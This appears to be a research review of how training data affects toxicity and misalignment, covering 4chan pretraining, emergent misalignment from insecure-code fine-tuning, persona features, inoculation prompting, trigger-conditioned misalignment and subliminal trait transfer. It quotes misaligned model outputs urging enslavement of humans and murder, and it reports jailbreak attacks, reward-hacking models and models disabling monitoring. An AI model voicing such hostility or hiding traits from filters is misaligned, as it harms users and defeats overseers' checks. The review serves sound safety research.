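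| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic than the C4 model treated the same way. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the steered C4 model. After fine-tuning and DPO, the lowest scores were at 10% or 15%, depending on the set of prompts. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment rather than treat 10% as a general recipe.

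The DPO result matters most in practice because DPO is widely used, while few commercial products are known to use inference-time intervention. The preference data also wasn't specifically about toxicity. With 10% 4chan data in pretraining, DPO lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.0, compared with 29.7 for the C4 model, at almost the same loss. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was only about two points, so the benefit depends heavily on the kind of post-training.

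Li and colleagues also ran the automated attack GCG on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of them for the C4 model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%. That difference between the models is 15 requests and could be due to chance. Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting text, so some attacks may have failed because the models' answers were confused.

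### Whether entanglement explains the benefit

The entanglement hypothesis predicts that steering will do less damage to the 4chan model than to the C4 model, but at the same strength it did more. Medium steering raised the loss by 0.23 for the 4chan model and 0.12 for the C4 model, while strong steering raised it by 0.61 and 0.28. An increase of 0.61 means the model gives the correct next token about 46% less probability on average. The damage may be greater because the same setting moves the activations further in the 4chan model.

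It is fairer to compare the models' losses at similar levels of toxicity. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model does much better, scoring 16.3 with weak steering at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model needs strong steering to reach 19.8, at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the trade-off is practically the same, with the 4chan model reaching 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the C4 model reaching 13.3 at 2.88. Li and colleagues say that weak steering of the 4chan model beats all the alternatives at the lowest loss. This claim is too strong, because strong steering of the C4 model gives a lower score on RealToxicityPrompts, and prompting has a lower loss.

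They also never calculated the entanglement measure for Olmo-1B, since nobody knows how many concepts such a model represents. They relied on probe accuracy instead, but a probe can be accurate even if the direction it finds overlaps with those of other concepts.

A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned to tell 4chan text from C4 text, and steering or DPO then pushed it away from writing like a 4chan user. Almost all the toxic text in this experiment came from 4chan, which has a distinctive style, while almost all the other training text came from C4. This shortcut would be less useful on the open web, where abuse is spread across many kinds of pages. Adding the same amount of polite forum text to a second model's training data, and the same amount of toxic text from varied sources to a third's, could test this explanation.

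Papers from 2025 and 2026 have discussed the claim, but none of those considered here repeats the 4chan experiment. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites the claim as counterintuitive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied how texts about AI affect a model's behaviour, reports findings consistent with it. The attack success rate that Maini and colleagues measured for training on safe pages alone is also consistent with the claim.

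Other researchers have asked whether the claim extends to dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons. They suggest that bad data may help only with tendencies such as toxicity, not with precise knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give a reason for the difference. They removed medical text from pretraining, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering others.

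When Rathi and Radford hid only the medical tokens, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and hardly refused anything else. When they removed whole documents, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that a model can recognise medical questions because the questions contain words it has never learned. This doesn't work for toxicity, since an insult can consist entirely of words the model knows from harmless text. The model needs to have seen those words used as an insult to recognise it.

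### Larger models and models without post-training

It's unclear whether these results hold for large models. Reflection trained Beam on about a thousand times as many tokens as the Olmo models in this experiment. If a corpus of Beam's size had the same share of hateful and violent pages as C4, about 0.3%, it would contain roughly 70 billion tokens of such text. The most toxic corpus in the 4chan experiment had fewer than 6 billion tokens of 4chan posts. A large model may therefore train on enough abuse to represent it well even after filtering, and adding more would then have the drawbacks without the benefit. This depends on whether the share of toxic text or the total amount matters, which the experiment can't determine.

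Adding 4chan text is a disadvantage for anyone who uses the model without post-training. Developers sometimes use a base model directly, for example to write varied training text for another model. With 10% 4chan data, the base model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts instead of 31.2, and the text it wrote for such uses would also be more toxic. Steering doesn't prevent this if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because other people can run the model without steering.

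Later training could also undo the benefit of DPO. Li and colleagues cite evidence that DPO bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text but leaves it in place. They didn't test whether their models stayed polite after further fine-tuning on harmless data, as Maini and colleagues did using school mathematics. If the politeness doesn't last, a company that adapted the 4chan model to its own data could end up with a more abusive model than if it had started from one trained on C4 alone.

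A model that only labels text is a better candidate for toxic training data, because it has to recognise abuse but never writes replies. Longpre and colleagues found that the inverse filter gave the best results on every toxicity recognition test they tried, and they recommend it to developers building models for that purpose.

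## Fine-tuning on narrow bad data that makes a model hostile in general

Fine-tuning can make a model hostile even when the training examples contain no abuse for a toxicity filter to detect. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code or wrong medical advice, makes a model misaligned on many unrelated subjects. The resulting model may later spread the problem by talking with other agents or writing training data for other models.

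### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, a user asked for code and the assistant replied, without comment, with code that contained a security flaw. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code on similar tasks, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time.

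The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

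In control experiments, models trained on secure code for the same tasks did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. An assistant that adds flaws to someone's program without telling them seems malicious, unlike one that provides them for a lesson.

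They also produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger would miss the misalignment.

Training data without code can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those sequences without the instruction. Many of the numbers had bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when a question's format resembled that of the training examples.

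### Toxic answers and bad advice

Some of these answers were toxic in the strict sense because they expressed contempt or hatred for people. The model trained on insecure code praised Nazi ideology. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AIs are superior to humans and that "humans should be enslaved by AI".

Other answers gave bad advice in a friendly tone. The model told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might cause wooziness, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. Neither answer insults or threatens the user, and a toxicity classifier might well give the first a low score. The 20% figure includes both kinds of answer, so it is not a toxicity rate.

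### How a sparse autoencoder finds the toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied memory summaries.) They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more of it than absurd ones.

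To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that describes the activations of a language model as a sum of features, each with its own direction:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations for one token, b is a constant list, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training brings the sum as close to x as possible while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. The network therefore has to describe each token with a few features, which makes the features easier to interpret. For a villain's threat in a novel, for instance, only the features for fiction, quoted speech and violence might be active.

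Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as the model processed part of its pretraining text. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning.

First, they ran both versions on 44 test questions and calculated how much each feature's average activity had risen. They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o along each feature's direction, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly. Finally, they looked at the texts on which these ten were most active.

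The strongest feature was number 10, so called because it had the tenth-largest increase. It is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and the model answered like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

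Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the bad ones because they make those answers more likely. The model would then pick up the characters' other behaviour too. There is some support for this in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to give wrong answers, whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

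The feature's name is a little misleading because it describes the pretraining texts, while the steering tests measured malicious intent and support for illegal or unethical acts. When Wang and colleagues broke the results down by type of behaviour, adding the feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. Nobody ran a toxicity classifier on the steered answers, so it is unknown how often they contain insults or threats.

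The increase in feature 10 also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is less surprising because Wang and colleagues chose the feature partly for its increase in some of the same misaligned models.

If the explanation is correct, the characters come from pretraining text, but filtering that text may not prevent the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues on four models with different selections of pretraining data. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been least misaligned before it.

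### How much bad data it takes and how little good data repairs it

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI varied the share of incorrect examples in datasets of 6,000 to find out how much bad data it takes to make a model misaligned. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were subtly wrong, and when 75% of the code examples were insecure. They warn that neither figure is a safe limit, since other work has altered a model's behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

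The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the test questions still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored 0% for misalignment on the same questions but was more deceptive in other tests. The feature could therefore serve as an early warning of misalignment.

Wang and colleagues needed very little good data to repair the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs. After they trained it further on secure programs for 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. That comes to 140 examples, though the paper reports 120 in its text and 200 in its summary table. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

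After 180 steps, some kinds of misbehaviour were still slightly above their original level on a broader set of tests. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on a different subject seems to suppress the broad misalignment without fully undoing what the model learned.

### Screening a dataset with persona vectors

A persona vector is a simpler way to find the direction of a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, in work with Anthropic. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, an automated procedure produces answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and records the model's activations for both. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

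v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

Steering a model away from the direction v weakens the trait. To screen a dataset, a developer can measure how much further each training answer lies along v than the answer the model would have given by itself. Examples with a large difference are likely to push the model towards the trait, so the developer can remove them before training.

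This method could catch examples that a toxicity classifier misses, because it uses the model's own representation of an answer rather than rude words. But the developer has to choose the trait in advance, and screening for hostility might not flag a flawed program if the link between flawed code and hostility only becomes visible after fine-tuning.

Comparing features before and after a trial fine-tuning run avoids that choice. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without any test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 whose activation had risen most. Someone then has to look through the list and recognise them.

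In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict how well aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. A developer could make such predictions before a trial run to decide which questions to test most thoroughly.

Steering a model after harmful fine-tuning appears to be less effective than repairing it with good data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty lowered the rate only to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. Steering it away from hostility might have worked better.

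### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in the dataset and adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) demonstrated it with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

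Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the one trained on insecure code continued to write it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%.

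Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising. Training changes a model more when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of some token in the insecure code from 1% to 50%. The loss for that token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, falls from 4.6 to 0.7, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. As this explanation predicts, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, while a very similar one that didn't mention them had no effect.

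Other results fit this explanation less well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often fail to bring out bad behaviour before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refuses. If an instruction doesn't make the bad behaviour more likely, it's hard to see how it could make the training examples less surprising. The best of ten rewordings, which asked the model to play a wicked advisor, brought out more misalignment.

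### Misalignment that appears only with certain cues

Several of these remedies work less well when the test questions resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the prompt had the user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

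Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when they asked for the answers as a Python string. With that format, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code, and some misalignment remained at 5%.

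The toxic persona feature had risen at that same share without any visible misalignment. The feature may therefore have been detecting misalignment that the usual questions didn't reveal. However, the two experiments used different kinds of good data, and Dubiński and colleagues didn't measure the feature.

Repairing the model with good data worked much better. A GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to answer with Python strings. This was ten times the rate without that request, but far below the rates for models trained on mixed data.

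Inoculation prompting had a larger gap. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction became misaligned again under harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking. This happened especially often when the models were told to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this. An operator who wants a frank chatbot could therefore bring back the hostility by accident.

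In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when the question used the format of the training examples. Adding an instruction during training to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing almost eliminated this in most training runs. But when the test included the same instruction, the rate was close to 100%. In some models, the opposite instruction, never to adopt such characters, also triggered the behavior.

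The educational control also needs a qualification. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. In one toxic answer, the model wrote that women belong in the kitchen. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, the model in which Betley and colleagues made the original finding, so that finding largely holds for GPT-4o.

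Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the test included the inoculation instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if it had written them itself.

### Stopping early and training more slowly

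Betley and colleagues doubted that the simplest remedy, stopping fine-tuning before misalignment appears, would work. They tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten steps during fine-tuning. After about 40 steps, its answers began to differ from those of a model trained on secure code. Its skill at writing insecure code was still improving, so stopping then would have meant losing part of that skill.

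Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each, and had another model rate the alignment of their completions of 240 sentences on a scale of 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. The average share of the coding skill across all seven runs was 93%.

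An early checkpoint with "no significant misalignment" may still be hostile occasionally, which matters for an agent that writes thousands of messages. If a model became violent in one completion out of a hundred, its average score would fall by at most 0.1 points. In one training run, even a difference of 1.34 points was not significant.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers access to earlier checkpoints, so for GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of the coding skill, and the gap in alignment shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. Zhang and colleagues had less success varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run in which a model learned its narrow task equally well and was better aligned in general.

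Whether early stopping works also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. Medical examples can induce misalignment even without training, when they are placed in the context. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless medical advice is closer to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety.

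### How much the rates depend on the model and the questions

The 20% figure for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a better estimate of how the model behaves on questions of this kind, and it is still far above zero. The rate would probably be lower on most of the messages an agent receives at work.

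The choice of model matters at least as much. Only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs on insecure code. Three others became misaligned in one run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites another study of open models, by Dickson, in which the rate was well under 1%. These results give some support to the claim that emergent misalignment is rare in open models trained on insecure code, but the medical results show that it isn't rare with every dataset.

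Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, come closest to measuring toxic output in the strict sense. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored abusive content separately from seven other kinds of misbehaviour. They left out test prompts on the subject of a model's training data, to avoid counting what it had learned directly. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these barely changed.

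Their measure is the increase in the rate of misbehaviour, divided by the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every answer shows the misbehaviour. If a model was abusive in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning, a shift of 0.31 would raise that to about 38%. The table gives averages over the datasets.

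| Model | Abusive content | Hostility to humans | Discrimination | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
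| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The number in each name gives the parameters in billions, and size explains little here. Ministral, the most abusive model after fine-tuning, has only 14 billion. It also lost almost seven percentage points on capability tests and became much less coherent, so part of its score may reflect general damage. Qwen3.8-27B was unaffected, possibly because its unusual architecture prevented the fine-tuning method from changing large parts of the network. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once.

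The test prompts target the misbehaviour in question, and a refusal counts as a good answer, so a model can score badly by going along with a prompt that invites abuse. These figures therefore don't measure how often a model insults somebody without provocation. The controls make it unlikely that the prompts alone caused the increase.

Domingues and colleagues also tested whether the usual eight questions give a fair picture. Across all 104 combinations, the misalignment rate on those questions accounted for 76% of the variation in abusive content, but only 28% of the variation in deception. The rate is thus a reasonable guide to toxicity but not to deception. It can still miss harmful changes, since insecure code, averaged over the eight models, produced a misalignment rate of zero but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

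The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that the rate changes considerably when a different model scores the same answers. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that research of this kind needs stronger evidence before anyone uses it to make decisions about releasing or regulating models.

Most of the training data in these experiments was deliberately bad and written by other models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also tried ordinary human mistakes, such as wrong mathematics solutions and vulnerable functions from public software. GPT-4o trained on these mistakes gave misaligned answers only when it also became incoherent, and the rate was below 1% among checkpoints that remained coherent. Careless human data therefore seems much less dangerous than data in which every answer is deliberately wrong.

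The result was different for an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults. Before narrow fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to the test questions were already misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems, and most of the others were reckless instructions or lists of insults that nobody had asked for. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data as much as tripled the rate, mainly by producing more answers of the same kinds.

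## A teacher model passing traits to a student through clean-looking data

A misaligned model can pass its misalignment to another model through training data that contains nothing objectionable. Researchers use the term subliminal learning for cases where a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from text with no apparent connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect, and Nature published the study in April 2026.

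### From teacher to student

Cloud and colleagues create a teacher by instructing or fine-tuning a copy of an ordinary model to have some trait. The teacher then writes texts of one narrow kind, such as number sequences, code or step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems. A filter deletes every text that refers to the trait. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining texts and test it for the trait.

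In the best-known experiment, researchers told the teacher model that it loved owls. The teacher then continued number sequences, and a filter discarded any answer that broke a strict format. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The control students also trained on numbers, so number training alone doesn't explain the preference.

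A misaligned teacher also passed its misalignment to a student through the numbers it generated, even after Cloud and colleagues removed those with bad associations. In another version, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning seemed aligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

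Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student model's reply to a user who was fed up with their husband. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student answered that "the best way to end suffering is by eliminating humanity". Neither user had asked for violence. Like the work on insecure code, these experiments measured misalignment as a whole, so they don't show how often a student would insult somebody.

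Such a student may behave well in most of its work. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a model rate prompts by how much room they leave for a misaligned answer that still makes sense. A question about a risky investment leaves a lot of room, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves very little. After narrow fine-tuning on bad data, models gave more misaligned answers to prompts with more room.

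### What the numbers carry

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed traces of the trait. They asked language models to classify the texts, showed a model examples in its context, and read many of the texts themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether number frequencies alone can pass on a trait in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Using Pythia-160M, a small open model without assistant training, they counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number. They then replaced every number in a new set of sequences with a random draw from those frequencies. The resulting sequences had no meaningful order and no relation to the prompt, but they kept 40% to 92% of the original effect. With a larger model, OLMo-1B, they kept only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers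 across answers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so order or context seems to matter more in that model.

This explains why the data is hard to filter. If a trait makes a teacher write 347 slightly more often than 512, no single sequence looks suspicious, and deleting any one of them changes almost nothing.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer is unavoidable in a simple case. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights (another word for parameters). Training the teacher on its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. The student then takes one small step of gradient descent, the standard training method, towards the teacher's outputs on any data at all. If this changes the student's weights by Δ_S, then

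Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0.

The product is positive when the two changes point partly in the same direction and zero when they are perpendicular, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

The proof is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each output on the chosen data changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. Gradient descent converts this difference back into a change of weights through the transpose of J, so for a step size η,

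Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJ Δ_T, and therefore Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖JΔ_T‖².

A squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on this data unchanged, in which case the student has nothing to imitate. If the step Δ_T strengthened the trait in the teacher, a step partly in the same direction also strengthens it in the student.

A hypothetical model with two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, illustrates this. Its hostility equals a, and its number output equals a + b. Training makes the teacher hostile by raising a to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. Training a student to imitate only that number output raises both weights equally, to 0.05 each, which gives the student half the teacher's hostility. A different student model might have hostility equal to a but a number output equal to b − a. Training it to output 0.1 raises b to 0.05 and lowers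 a to −0.05, so it becomes less hostile than it started.

Real training takes many steps, and after the first one the student no longer has the weights for which the theorem holds. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied training over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and learned to match only its three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of digits on average without having trained on any digit images, compared with 10% for guessing.

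At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of the steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the shared part from each step, the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before but its accuracy dropped to 10%, so this small but persistent bias had produced the whole effect.

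This fix requires knowing the trait in advance and having data to measure it. Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, a published method that keeps the student's outputs close to its original ones early in training and then gradually relaxes this constraint, but accuracy was still 49%.

### A direction in the model's activations

The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because an instruction changes the teacher's outputs without changing its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that does. The paper compares two directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B: v_teacher, the change that the instruction produces, and v_student, the change that fine-tuning produces. Each is calculated like a persona vector, as a difference between average activations.

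As training went on, the student's direction, v_student, came to resemble the teacher's, v_teacher. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the change along v_student after training removed more than half of the trait. A single direction therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the effect in these models.

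The mechanism also explains why some traits don't pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals in Qwen. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), steering along v_teacher never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference either. Hostility is probably easier to transmit than a preference for one of these four animals, since OpenAI's researchers could make GPT-4o misaligned by steering it along its toxic persona feature.

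The training method matters a great deal. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the transfer of traits to LoRA, and Blank and colleagues found no transfer without LoRA in the language models they tested. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M.

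Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) help reconcile these results in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student trained on all its weights named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible LoRA matrices did so 87% of the time. With much more data, training all the weights also transmitted the preference. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights, which developers often use to prevent unwanted side effects of fine-tuning, made the transfer stronger.

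### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that traits largely fail to transfer when the teacher and student have different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. Traits did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Work from 2026 has weakened this limit without overturning it. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows the share of students that did, and their median gain in percentage points.

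| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would rarely put more than about 5% of students above every control, so some transfer occurs even between unrelated models. But it is much weaker than between related models, and the medians exclude students that acquired nothing. The strongest cases between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

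Ordinary prose may transmit a teacher's traits better than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers everyday requests and a filter removes answers that hint at its preference. The remaining answers can influence students with a different base model. Later work found that people and language models could often identify subtle traces of the preference in these answers, so part of this transfer is ordinary learning from content.

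Answers without such traces don't seem to pass traits to a student with a different base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered everyday requests, and students were trained on its answers. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

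Llama produced the rewritten web pages in Maini and colleagues' corpus. The models trained on them started from their own random weights, so any trait of Llama's should have passed to them only weakly. But Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthens the transfer, and their experiments used far less text than Llama wrote.

### Self-descriptions as training data

A model's descriptions of itself can also misalign other models. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on unpopular tastes in art and music. They then asked the misaligned model questions about itself from a dataset on AI consciousness, and fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on the answers.

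Averaged over four tests, the student was slightly more misaligned than the teacher that had written the answers. Answers from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The increase came entirely from two tests set in a workplace, where the model can try to disable its monitoring or frame a human colleague to gain power. In ordinary conversation, the student was less misaligned than its teacher. The result is therefore weak evidence about toxic speech, and it comes from one model and one dataset.

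The transfer that Tagade and colleagues demonstrated may not be subliminal, because a misaligned model's description of itself, unlike a number sequence, can express its attitudes openly. They mention the spread of misalignment in multi-agent systems as a possible consequence. Agents do describe themselves to each other, but the demonstrated danger arises when a developer collects such descriptions and fine-tunes a model on them.

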